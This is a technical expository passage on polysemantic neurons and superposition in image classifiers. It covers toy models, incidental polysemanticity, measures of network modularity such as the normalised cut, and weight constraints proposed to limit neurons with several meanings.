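The hidden units described so far can take negative values. The neurons in InceptionV1 use ReLU, so they cannot represent a cat with a positive activation and a car with a negative one. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer, using ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks for each setting and examined the best. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When features were present 20% to 50% of the time, three neurons each represented one feature and the other two shared three features. At 5% to 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic.

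A simplified version of the code for three features in two neurons shows how a neuron like 4e:55 can be useful. Suppose the features are "cat", "car" and "clock", each either 0 or 1, and the neurons compute

neuron 1 = ReLU(cat + car − clock), neuron 2 = ReLU(cat − car + clock).

| Picture contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 1 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to cats and cars, and neuron 2 responds to cats and clocks. The next layer can recover each feature: "cat" is ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1), "car" is ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2), and "clock" is ReLU(neuron 2 − neuron 1). The code fails for a picture with both a car and a clock, because their effects cancel and neither the "car" nor the "clock" output activates.

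Elhage and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this experiment, which is that reconstructing the inputs does not require a ReLU on the hidden layer, so the network avoids using it where possible. They therefore set another task that does require it, computing the absolute value of each feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If features don't share neurons, each one needs two, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 of the 100 features. When features were present at least 30% of the time, all the neurons were monosemantic. Slightly polysemantic neurons appeared at 10%, and at 0.1% every neuron was highly polysemantic.

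At the levels in between, the most important features tended to have monosemantic neurons. Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Such a neuron would look monosemantic in a short list of its top images.

These experiments show that superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, and under what conditions it does. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Training details also matter. For example, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, changes the degree of superposition in toy models.

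### A car detector mixed into dog neurons

The best-known example from a real vision model is a circuit in InceptionV1. Layer 4c contains the car detector that responds to windows above wheels. Olah and colleagues found that the weights pass its signal to a number of neurons in the next layer, 4d, that mainly detect dogs, rather than to another, perhaps better, car detector. The first clearly polysemantic neurons in *Feature Visualization* also appear in 4d.

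Later layers can still tell cars from dogs because each activates a different combination of these neurons. The two combinations overlap a little, which does no harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. A large layer can hold many such combinations if each is treated as a direction and the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular. A layer of 1,000 neurons has at most 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Two random combinations in such a layer typically have a cosine of only about 0.03. InceptionV1 also has many neurons for distinguishing around a hundred kinds of dog, which may be why some of them also carry the car signal.

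Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because the network had already separated cars from dogs in layer 4c before the next set of weights mixed them again. On their account, this mixing frees neurons for more important tasks. The circuit fits that account well, but they did not measure whether accuracy would fall if cars had a neuron of their own in the next layer.

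### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that polysemantic neurons can form even when there are enough neurons for every feature, which they call incidental polysemanticity. The LessWrong post *Incidental polysemanticity*, a preliminary report on the work, explains the mechanism.

Training starts from random weights, so by chance one neuron responds to dogs slightly more than the other neurons do. Training strengthens this response until the neuron is a dog detector. If the same neuron also starts with the strongest response to airplanes, it may end up representing both.

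This requires a process that concentrates each feature in a single neuron. In the toy model, L1 regularization does this. It adds the absolute values of all hidden activations to the loss, multiplied by a constant λ (unrelated to the λ of Scherlis and colleagues). The model resembles that of Elhage and colleagues, but it has no biases and at least as many hidden neurons as features, and every input contains exactly one feature at full strength. The activations for feature i are then simply its weights, and the loss is

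L = Σ_i [ (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ Σ_k |W_ik| ],

where W_ik is the weight between feature i and neuron k. The first term favours arrows of length 1, which the network needs in order to reconstruct each feature at full strength. The second penalises interference, and the third is the L1 penalty.

Leaving interference aside, two forces act on each weight. The first term pushes the weight away from zero with a strength of (1 − |W_i|²)|W_ik|, which is proportional to the weight's size (up to a constant factor). The L1 penalty pushes it towards zero with the same strength λ whatever its size. Weights larger than

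θ = λ / (1 − |W_i|²)

therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. Suppose λ is 0.01 and |W_i|² is 0.9, so that θ is 0.1. A weight of 0.2 has an upward push of 0.02 against a downward push of 0.01, so it grows. A weight of 0.05 has an upward push of only 0.005, so it shrinks. As the arrow's length approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates larger and larger weights, until the feature has only one left. A penalty on *squared* activations would not pick a winner in this way, because its downward push would also be proportional to the weight's size.

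A simple calculation gives the number of collisions. Suppose each of n features is equally likely to settle on any of m neurons. Whichever neuron the first feature of a pair settles on, the second has a 1/m chance of settling on the same one. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of colliding pairs is

n(n − 1)/2m.

With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, this is 4,950/1,000, or about 5, even though at least 900 neurons remain unused.

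Not all of these collisions last. If both features have a positive weight on the neuron, or both a negative one, they interfere, and at least one of the weights soon falls to zero. If the weights have opposite signs, the ReLU on the output removes the interference, and the neuron keeps both features. The signs are opposite in half of all cases, so the predicted number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/4m, or 2.5 in the example. The post reports a test of this prediction on trained networks with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons for the smallest network and 4 for the largest. The measured numbers followed the predicted trend, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

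Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to prevent accidents. In principle, superposition becomes unnecessary once there are as many neurons as features, but accidental sharing persists until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, or 100 million neurons for 10,000 features. But accidents also depend on the starting weights and the course of training, so a small change to either might prevent them. The post suggests copying a polysemantic neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

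Several assumptions limit how far this model applies to vision models. The surviving polysemantic neurons have a positive activation for one feature and a negative activation for the other, but a ReLU neuron such as 4e:55 cannot have a negative activation. Collisions with two positive weights would look more like 4e:55, but training breaks these up. The post suggests that a neuron could also keep two features if the context showed which one was present, but models this only in its working notes.

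A reader of the post objected that its inputs never contain two features at once, and predicted that polysemantic neurons would mostly disappear if features often occurred together. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. That is reasonable for cats and cars, but the post's experiments do not vary how often features occur together.

Networks in practice also seldom use L1 regularization of activations. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* reports that noise in the neurons can cause accidental sharing too, so the effect does not depend on L1. Elhage and colleagues found that L1 regularization of hidden activations easily removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss. This complicates the use of a penalty to prevent polysemantic neurons, because L1 could remove superposition while making accidental collisions permanent.

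### Polysemanticity without superposition

Superposition is the claim that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Polysemanticity describes only what a neuron responds to, so a layer can contain polysemantic neurons without superposition, as the accidental collisions show. Researchers have described several other ways for this to happen.

Features may simply not line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two features and two neurons, and the neurons compute

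neuron 1 = (x₁ + x₂)/√2, neuron 2 = (x₂ − x₁)/√2.

Both neurons respond to both features. But the features' arrows have only been rotated by 45 degrees and are still perpendicular, so the next layer can recover x₁ exactly as (neuron 1 − neuron 2)/√2. Because a rotation changes the neurons' responses but not the angles between features, Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition based on those angles. Under this definition, features are in superposition if their arrows overlap and a single readout can still recover each of them accurately enough.

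Such rotations are most likely where no nonlinear function acts on the individual numbers, as in the running total to which a transformer's layers add their results. Rotating that total and adjusting the surrounding weights to match would leave the network's behavior unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore usually reserve the word "neuron" for places where something, such as a ReLU, distinguishes the individual axes from other directions. In the example, a ReLU would erase the negative values of neuron 2. A ReLU encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

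Even with a ReLU, some computations naturally mix their inputs. To multiply two numbers x and y, a network can use the identity

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²]/4

and approximate each square with a few ReLU neurons. These neurons respond to both x and y, although the layer has only two features to represent. Whether they are polysemantic is partly a matter of description, since one could also say that they detect the sum and the difference.

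Noise during training is another possible cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) lists the hypothesis that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, leads to redundant representations. If only one neuron represented a feature, the network would lose that feature whenever dropout switched the neuron off. Spreading each feature over several neurons reduces this risk, but some of those neurons may then also represent other features.

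In a nonlinear code, the size of a single activation encodes more than one value. For example, a neuron could store two digits as 10a + b, so that an activation of 37 means that "cat" has strength 3 and "car" has strength 7. Elhage and colleagues accept that networks could use such codes but expect them to be inefficient, because unpacking them takes several layers, whereas the next layer can immediately use a feature stored as a direction.

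In a compositional code, only the combination of active neurons has a meaning. Elhage and colleagues give the example of sixteen objects: four shapes, each in four colours. Eight neurons could represent them, with one neuron per shape and one per colour. Four neurons would be enough if each object had its own pattern of on and off neurons, since 2⁴ = 16. Each neuron would then be active for eight of the objects, which need not have anything in common.

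Whether this counts as superposition depends on what counts as a feature. The layer's four neurons represent sixteen features if each object is a feature, but only four if each on-off digit is one, and none of those four has a name in ordinary language. Elhage and colleagues are not fully satisfied with any definition of "feature", but their working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. By that standard, "cat" and "car" are presumably separate features, while an arbitrary digit in a code is not.

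### Evidence from real vision models

Superposition has the most support in real vision models, though the evidence is indirect. Besides the car circuit, Elhage and colleagues point out that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. Their toy models predict this if later features are rarer, as a floppy ear is rarer than an edge. But part of the trend may come from how people judge neurons, since it is easier to see that cats and cars are unrelated than to decide whether two textures are.

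The car circuit alone does not rule out accidental mixing, because features in the model of Lecomte and colleagues are also perfectly separate in the input and become mixed in the next layer. The spread of the car signal across several neurons is stronger evidence for superposition. Accidental sharing, at least in the form that L1 regularization produces, should leave each feature in a single neuron.

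Dravid and colleagues' results suggest that larger vision models have a higher share of polysemantic neurons, a trend that is harder to interpret. Under either explanation, adding neurons should make polysemantic neurons rarer if the number of features stays the same. Either explanation can account for the trend if the number of features grows faster than the number of neurons in larger models.

The evidence for accidental polysemanticity comes mainly from toy models. Shi and colleagues write that Lecomte and colleagues also observed it in trained models, but do not say whether any of those models handled images. We should expect rotated features in the running total of a vision transformer such as CLIP's, because the architecture gives the individual axes no special role. They are a less natural explanation for 4e:55, because InceptionV1 applies a ReLU to each neuron, which gives the individual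 axes a special role.

There is weak evidence of nonlinear codes in InceptionV1. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) found that scaling the activations of one layer changes what later layers represent, even though scaling does not change their direction. The evidence is weak because the biases in later layers do not scale with the activations, so some change would occur even if all features were directions. Compositional codes remain a theoretical possibility for image classifiers.

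Proving superposition directly would require showing that a real layer has more recoverable features than neurons. Shi and colleagues note that a list of neurons with several labels each cannot show this. Sparse autoencoders often find more features than a layer has neurons, but that is not proof either. Shi and colleagues cite a test in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common measures.

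Nobody knows how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is necessary and how much is accidental, and *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the final weights are enough to distinguish the two. If a weight constraint removed polysemantic neurons from a vision model of fixed size without lowering accuracy, that would suggest they were not necessary in that model.

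## Why do they make it hard to split a network into modules?

Large networks have too many neurons to understand one at a time. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, notes that modern networks have up to trillions of weights, and that one neuron can connect to more than 10,000 others. Researchers therefore want to divide a network into modules, larger parts that they can study separately, much as a programmer can understand one function of a program without reading the rest. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats this division as the first step in reverse engineering a network. A network's existing parts make poor modules because neurons can be polysemantic, and so can attention heads, which move information between tokens in a transformer.

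If each module had its own job, engineers could also test modules one at a time or take one out. *Module pruning* would mean finding the part of a network responsible for something unwanted, such as deception, setting its weights to zero, and retraining the rest to recover any lost performance. This is speculative, and it works well only if that part does little else. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars belongs to two parts, so removing one part would also damage the other.

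### Structural and functional modules

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish two kinds of modularity. A network is structurally modular if its neurons fall into groups with dense connections inside each group and few between groups. It is functionally modular if the groups do distinct jobs. Drawing on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, they describe a functional module as one that carries out part of a larger task, responds only to certain kinds of input, has limited access to outside information, and can be damaged without affecting the other modules.

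Interpretability needs functional modules, but structural modules are easier to find because they can be identified from the weights without running the network. Much of the research on modules therefore starts with the weights and then checks whether the groups also have separate functions. Unit 4e:55 makes both kinds of module harder to separate. It responds to two kinds of input, so damage to it could affect two functions, and it links neurons that would otherwise be only weakly connected.

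### The normalised cut

To measure structural modularity, Filan and coauthors turn the network into a graph. Each neuron is a point, and each connection is a line whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. In a convolutional network, each point is a whole channel, and a line's strength is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting two channels. They leave out the biases.

The *volume* of a group of neurons is the total strength of all the connections attached to its members. A connection between two members counts twice, once for each end. For a division into k groups, X₁ to X_k, the normalised cut is

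n-cut = Σ_i (weight leaving X_i) / (volume of X_i).

Each term in the cut is the share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group, so dividing the cut by k, the number of groups, gives the average share. A low cut means the groups are well separated. The number of groups must be fixed in advance, because a single group containing the whole network always has a cut of 0.

Suppose a cat neuron receives input from detectors of whiskers, ears and furry legs, and a car neuron receives input from detectors of wheels, windows and bumpers. All six weights are 1. If each neuron forms a group with its own three detectors, no connections run between the groups, so the cut is 0.

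Now merge the two into a single neuron that keeps all six connections, and place it with the cat detectors. This group has a volume of 9, made up of 6 for the merged neuron and 1 for each of the three detectors. The car detectors have a volume of 3. Three connections cross between the groups, so the cut is

3/9 + 3/3 ≈ 1.33.

Placing the merged neuron with the car detectors gives the same result. A two-way split of this graph that separates m detectors from the merged neuron has a cut of 1 + m/(12 − m), which is smallest for m = 1. The best split therefore separates a single detector, such as the one for whiskers, from all the other cat and car detectors, with a cut of 1/1 + 1/11 = 12/11, or about 1.09. The best split has changed even though the six detectors are as specialised as before and only one neuron is different.

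In a large network, no known method finds the lowest cut in a reasonable time, so Filan uses an approximation called spectral clustering. Let A be the table of connection strengths and D the table with each neuron's total connection strength on its diagonal. The algorithm computes

L = I − D⁻¹A,

where I is the identity matrix, and finds the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly connected neurons have similar numbers. The k numbers for a neuron serve as its coordinates, and a standard algorithm, k-means, then groups neurons whose coordinates are close together.

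In the example with separate cat and car neurons, the two smallest eigenvalues are both 0. Their eigenvectors can be chosen so that the first is 1 for the cat group and 0 elsewhere, and the second is 1 for the car group and 0 elsewhere. All neurons in a group then have identical coordinates, so the algorithm separates the groups perfectly. After the merger, the second-smallest eigenvalue rises to 1. Five independent eigenvectors share this value, and nothing favours dividing the six detectors by concept over dividing them any other way.

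### One weight with many meanings

Shared neurons also make individual weights harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues give the example of a neuron with five meanings that connects to another neuron with five meanings. The single weight between them stands for 25 connections, one for each pair of meanings. If every feature had its own neuron, there would be 25 separate weights. Many of them might be zero, and a researcher could examine the others one by one.

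The code that stores cats, cars and clocks in two neurons is a small example of the difficulty. Neuron 1 responds to cats and cars, and neuron 2 to cats and clocks. The next layer detects a cat if the two activations add up to more than 1, a car if neuron 1 is more active than neuron 2, and a clock if neuron 2 is more active than neuron 1.

Neuron 1 has a weight of 1 to both the "cat" output and the "car" output, so one can't tell from those weights alone which feature it helps to recover in each case. One also has to look at neuron 2, which has a weight of 1 to "cat" and −1 to "car". In a real layer, a feature may be spread over many neurons, and one would have to look at the weights of all of them.

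The normalised cut also can't find the three pathways in this network. Every input connects to both hidden neurons, both hidden neurons connect to every output, and every weight is either 1 or −1. The graph ignores signs, so all its connections have the same strength. If each feature had its own hidden neuron, the same three outputs would come from three unconnected groups, and the cut would be 0.

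### Removing a shared neuron

Researchers often test what a neuron does by ablation, which means replacing its activation with zero or with its average and observing what goes wrong. In the cat, car and clock network, setting one hidden neuron to zero has these effects:

| Hidden layer | Output for a cat | Output for a car | Output for a clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Cat | Car | Clock |
| Neuron 1 set to zero | Clock | None | Clock |
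| Neuron 2 set to zero | Car | Car | None |

Suppose an engineer removes neuron 1 to stop the network from recognising cars. This works, but the network now also mistakes cats for clocks. There is no neuron whose removal would affect only cars. This result could also mislead a researcher studying how the network is organised. Because the network fails on cats and cars together, they seem to depend on a common processing step, when they are only stored in the same neuron.

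### Clusters in trained networks

Filan measured the normalised cut of ordinary image classifiers, usually with 12 groups. A cut means little by itself, since a few large weights among many small ones can produce clusters by chance. Filan therefore compared each trained network with shuffled copies, 50 for small networks and 100 for large ones, with the same weights in each layer but in random places. If the trained network has a lower cut than its copies, the arrangement of the weights must be responsible.

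The small networks learned to classify handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10). For some of them, training included pruning, which here set 90% of the weights to zero. The large networks were ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained. Dividing the cuts by 12 gives the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of the group:

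| Network | Share leaving, trained | Share leaving, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 84% | 85% |
| Fully connected, MNIST, with dropout and pruning | 70% | 77% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 68% | 32% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, with dropout, L2 penalty and pruning | 51% | 67% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 65% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34% | 35% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 24% | 24% |

All six ImageNet networks had a lower cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. The fully connected networks had a lower cut than all 50 of their shuffled copies, as long as they were trained without a penalty on large weights. Smaller convolutional networks were usually no more clustered than their shuffled copies, and the VGG networks for CIFAR-10 were more clustered than theirs only with both dropout and pruning.

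These differences are mostly reliable but small. In VGG-16, nearly two thirds of a typical group's connection weight leads to other groups, so nobody could study such a group in isolation. ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 have much lower cuts, but so do their shuffled copies. This is probably because an algorithm can always divide a deep network into blocks of consecutive layers, and shuffling the weights within layers leaves those blocks intact.

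The CIFAR-10 network without dropout or pruning is odd, because shuffling *lowers* its cut by more than half. A low cut does not guarantee a useful division. In some other networks, Filan found extremely low cuts that came from splitting off tiny, almost disconnected groups of neurons, and something similar may have happened in these shuffled copies.

Some of the clustering comes from learning. Filan trained networks on random noise with random labels. Networks that failed to learn the labels clustered no better than their shuffled copies. When there were few enough examples to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised them and clustered better than all of their shuffled copies.

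The evidence that the clusters reflect separate tasks is weaker. In one test, each picture contained two digits side by side, and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. A network could devote some neurons to each half and combine the results at the end. Networks trained on this task with pruning had a cut of 8.46, compared with 9.18 for shuffled copies. In a control task where both halves always showed the same digit, the figures were 8.92 and 9.04, a much smaller gap. But when clothing replaced the digits, the gap was nearly the same in both tasks. In another test, the training data mixed digits with pictures of vertical lines. If the two kinds of picture had produced separate modules, the cut should have been lower than for either kind alone, but it fell between the two.

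It is not known how much of the weight between groups comes from polysemantic neurons. Neurons with a single meaning can also connect groups, as a neuron for fur does because it is useful for recognising cats, dogs and bears. Preventing polysemantic neurons would therefore remove one obstacle to modules, but it would not guarantee that modules form.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, expected dropout to make networks less modular by spreading functions over many neurons. In 249 small networks trained on MNIST, it instead raised modularity scores more than any other form of regularisation. It did so by turning groups of neurons into near-copies of one another, presumably so that one could replace another that was switched off. These near-copies cluster together, but they are not a module in the ordinary sense. Lange and colleagues suggest that the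 copying may also explain why dropout lowered the normalised cut.

### Do the clusters have separate jobs?

Filan and coauthors then tested whether clusters are functional modules, using two properties that a computer can measure. A cluster is *important* if the network loses accuracy without it, and *coherent* if its neurons respond to related things. They divided each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random, equally sized sets of neurons from the same layer.

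To test importance, they removed each piece and measured the loss of accuracy, x. With μ for the average loss from removing the random sets, the effect is

2x / (x + μ).

The effect measure is 1 if a cluster matters as much as a random set of neurons, and about 1.33 if it matters twice as much. For clusters based on the weights of the whole network, the average effect was 1.21 in VGG-16 but only 0.93 in ResNet-18. Even in ResNet-18, unusually many clusters ranked near the top when compared with their random sets. So clustering finds some important groups, but a typical cluster may matter no more than neurons picked at random.

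In one test of coherence, the researchers used feature visualization to generate, for each piece, an image that activated all its neurons as strongly as possible. Pieces of clusters reached slightly higher total activations than random sets, with average effects of 1.04 in VGG-16 and 1.06 in VGG-19. This suggests that the neurons in a piece respond to related features, though a group of nearly identical neurons would also pass.

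Filan argues that copies are not the whole explanation, because VGG networks trained without dropout or weight penalties also had important and coherent clusters, even though they should contain fewer copies. But the thesis prints identical numbers for those networks in its tables of removal tests and image tests. At least one set is presumably a copying error, which makes this evidence hard to rely on.

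Another test of coherence comes closest to checking for the modules people usually hope to find, such as a cat module and a car module. Removing one of these should damage some classes much more than others, so the researchers measured the gap between the most and least affected classes. The clusters in VGG-16 had an average effect of 0.79 on this measure, which means that removing them damaged the classes *more* evenly than removing random neurons did. Almost none of the networks had clusters that specialised by class.

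Polysemantic neurons could cause this result, since removing one harms performance on several classes. But clusters might also detect features that every class needs, such as textures, and the tests do not distinguish between the two explanations.

Researchers can also group neurons in more than one way. Lange and colleagues grouped them either by how they respond to the input or by how they affect the output, using four measures of each kind. The clusters mostly agreed within each kind but not between the two. This disagreement was already present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. Researchers may therefore need to divide a network one way to study what its modules detect and another way to study how they affect the output.

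### Nearly complete separation

Perhaps clusters in ordinary networks lack separate jobs because they are not separate enough. Béna and Goodman tested this by building a network from two separate modules of 25 neurons, each of which received its own handwritten digit. The network had to output one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. The obvious division of labour is for each module to recognise its own digit and send the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd.

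They varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed, and measured structural modularity with

Q = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

Q is 0 if the modules are fully connected and 0.5 if there are no connections between them. Three tests measured each module's specialisation: how well its activity could be used to identify each digit, how much removing it harmed recognition of each digit, and how similar its activity stayed when only one digit changed.

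Specialisation was weak even with Q above 0.4, a level usually considered very modular, and rose sharply only close to the maximum. An earlier version of the study, Béna and Goodman's *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, used modules of 100 neurons. Two of its three measures began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, meaning that fewer than 1% of the possible connections existed.

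This is less surprising given how many connections remain between the modules. With 25 neurons per module, there are 625 possible connections in each direction, and a Q of 0.4 leaves about 69 of them, far more than are needed to carry one bit. Each module can learn a good deal about the other's digit, and nothing in the training discourages it.

The modules specialised less when the two digits tended to be the same. When both modules received both digits, they specialised mainly if each was too small to recognise both on its own. In superposition, a shortage of neurons makes features share them, but here a shortage led the modules to divide the work. Both effects can occur together, so modules can specialise even while the neurons inside each one have several meanings.

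These networks are tiny and have only two modules, so the thresholds may not carry over to image classifiers, but the general warning probably does. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) also cautions that separating modules in the architecture does not guarantee that they take on meaningful roles. It reports getting modules for categories such as dogs or vehicles by making modules compete for inputs instead.

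### Weights and the flow of information

Critics of graph measures object that weights are a poor guide to how much information passes between neurons. For example, suppose a chain runs from an input through two ReLU neurons to an output, with three weights of 1. Splitting it in the middle gives a cut of 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. If the first neuron's incoming weight and bias are multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight is divided by 10, the network computes the same function, because a ReLU's output scales with its input. But the middle weight is now 0.1, and the cut falls to about 0.05. Filan recognises this problem and rescales the weights to a standard size when training networks to have a low cut.

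Leaving out the biases causes another error. A neuron whose bias is so negative that it never activates passes on no information, but its connections are still counted in full. How much information a neuron can convey also depends on how often it activates. A neuron active for half of all pictures can convey up to one bit per picture by being on or off, while one active for 1% of pictures can convey only about 0.08 bits.

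Measuring which neurons are active together does not solve the problem, because detectors of cats and sofas may often fire together when cats sit on sofas, even if neither detector sends anything to the other. A better test would be to artificially change the activations in one group and measure how much the other group responds. Doing this for every possible division of a large network would take far too much computation, and there is no agreed measure of modularity based on this test.

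This criticism applies more to the measurements than to the difficulty of splitting the network into modules. If a neuron that responds to both cats and cars is in the cat group, changing the car detectors changes activity in that group, and a measure based on information would also show this.

### Modules made of directions

A different objection is that a module could be a set of directions, called a subspace, instead of a set of neurons. This follows from Olah and colleagues' description of features as directions, or combinations of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for such modules in vision models, language models and small networks trained on several tasks. They often found modular subspaces in networks whose neurons did not form clear modules. In the vision models, removing a subspace could separate the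 content of an image from its style, even though both used overlapping sets of neurons.

The cat, car and clock network, for example, has a cat module even though no set of neurons corresponds to it. Neither hidden neuron is specific to cats, but only cats activate both. Subtracting the average of the two activations from each neuron removes one direction from the hidden layer. The network then produces no output for a cat but still recognises cars and clocks.

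The same network also shows the limits of the approach. Replacing both activations with their average removes the other direction, which is the difference between the two neurons. This leaves cats intact but destroys both cars and clocks. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes a different direction, which destroys cars and spares clocks, but the network then mistakes cats for clocks. No single direction removes cars alone, because cats stay intact only when the difference is removed, and clocks depend on that difference too. In superposition there are always more features than independent directions, so not every feature can be removed without affecting others.

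Saha and colleagues separated broad functions such as content and style, which need far fewer subspaces than a layer has dimensions. Their results give good reason to doubt that polysemantic neurons rule out modules altogether, but less reason to expect a clean module for every concept. Subspaces also take more work to find than neurons, because researchers cannot tell from the architecture which directions to examine.

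## Which weight constraints have been proposed, and what can each rule out?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that training might prevent polysemantic neurons, but they did not propose a way to do it. They compared the problem to research on disentangled representations, which tries to make separate parts of a network represent separate properties of the data. They noted that this research tends to deal with features that are already known. Nobody has a full list of the features in an image classifier, so a constraint on the weights has to work without one.

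Researchers introduced most weight constraints for other reasons, such as higher accuracy. To see what each one implies for polysemantic neurons, it helps to apply it to the neuron

a = ReLU(cat + car − 0.5),

where "cat" and "car" are the outputs of two detectors in the previous layer. A hard limit might forbid this neuron, and a penalty might make it more costly than the alternatives. The verdicts on it, and the small worked examples behind them, are deductions from the formulas and not published results, unless they come with the name of a paper.

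### Limits on the size of the weights

The simplest constraint limits the length of a neuron's list of incoming weights:

√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) ≤ c.

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), the paper that introduced dropout, limits the overall size of each neuron's weights to reduce errors on new data. If a training step pushes a neuron's weights over the limit, the method divides them all by the same number, so they cannot grow very large however big the step is.

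A limit on incoming weights alone excludes nothing, as long as some later weights are free to grow. For example, the cat-and-car neuron has incoming weights of 1 and 1, which gives a length of about 1.41, above a limit of c = 0.5. Dividing its incoming weights and bias by 4 reduces the length to 0.35 and its activations to a quarter of what they were. Multiplying its outgoing weights by 4 compensates exactly. Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) note in *Path-SGD* that such rescaling works for any ReLU neuron and any positive factor.

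If every layer has a limit, this compensation isn't possible for the output layer, because no layer follows it. A scaled-down network with the same neurons can still satisfy the limits. If the biases shrink to match, all the class scores shrink by the same factor, so the highest-scoring class stays the same and the network only becomes less confident.

Rescaling cannot get around weight decay so easily. This common penalty adds up the squares of all the weights in the network:

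λ Σ w².

Smaller incoming weights require larger outgoing weights, and the penalty counts both. If the cat-and-car neuron has a single outgoing weight of 1, its squared weights add up to 3, and rescaling can lower the total only to 2√2, or about 2.83. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) gives the general result, the neural balance theorem, which states that in a network that minimises the loss with weight decay, the incoming and outgoing weight vectors of each ReLU neuron have the same length. Weight decay therefore penalises the cat-and-car neuron even after rescaling, but does not rule it out.

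Neyshabur and colleagues propose the path norm, a measure that rescaling cannot change. Its simplest version multiplies the weights along each path from an input to an output, then adds up the absolute values of these products. They aimed to improve training, and found that ordinary gradient descent does much worse when it starts from unevenly rescaled weights, even though the network initially computes the same function.

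### Limits on the number of connections

A different kind of constraint limits how many inputs a neuron can have:

‖w‖₀ ≤ k,

where ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero incoming weights. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the hypothesis behind such limits, which is that polysemantic neurons come from dense connections, because these involve each neuron in many unrelated computations.

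The best-known recent example is a sparse language model by Gao and coauthors. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains, their method keeps only the largest weights in each table after every training step and sets the rest to zero. It gradually keeps fewer weights during training, in some cases ending with less than 1% of the total. A limit on a whole table is looser than a limit on each neuron. If a table connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others and keeps 1% of its weights, each neuron has ten inputs on average, but without a further rule one neuron could have 500.

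The cat-and-car neuron needs only two inputs, so any k of 2 or more allows it. Setting k = 1 forbids it, but then a neuron can only pass on a single input, perhaps with a threshold. If every neuron had one input, each output of an image classifier would depend on a single pixel value.

For intermediate values of k, the number of inputs a neuron has is a poor guide to the number of meanings it has. Olah and colleagues describe a network that assembles a dog head from eyes, snout, fur and tongue. A limit of k = 3 inputs would prevent a neuron from combining these four in one step, but would allow a neuron that responds to whiskers, wheels and clock faces.

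The limit excludes some polysemantic neurons. A neuron that detects cats from three parts and cars from three others needs six inputs. But if the previous layer has a detector for each object, two inputs are enough. In InceptionV1, layer 4c has a car detector, so a dog neuron in layer 4d needs only one more input channel to respond to cars as well.

Superposition can also survive a strict limit. In one possible code, each feature activates its own pair of neurons, a and b, and the next layer recovers it as

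ReLU(a + b − 1).

Each feature connects to a pair of neurons, and any two pairs share at most one neuron, so a single feature at full strength never triggers the output for another. If 1,000 neurons have ten inputs each, the 10,000 connections are enough for 5,000 features with two connections each, and every neuron responds to ten features.

Errors can occur when two features appear together, because their four neurons also form four other pairs. But only about 1% of the 499,500 possible pairs represent a feature, so the chance of a false detection is about 4%. The limit does not rule out such a code, though training may not produce one.

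### L1 penalties

An L1 penalty on the weights adds up their absolute values:

λ Σ |w|.

An L1 penalty on weights reduces those that contribute little to exactly zero, much as the L1 penalty on activations does for activations. It encourages the network to have few connections but doesn't require it, so it cannot rule out the cat-and-car neuron. For λ = 0.0001, a connection of weight 1 adds 0.0001 to the loss, and the network does better keeping that connection if removing it would raise the rest of the loss by more than 0.0001.

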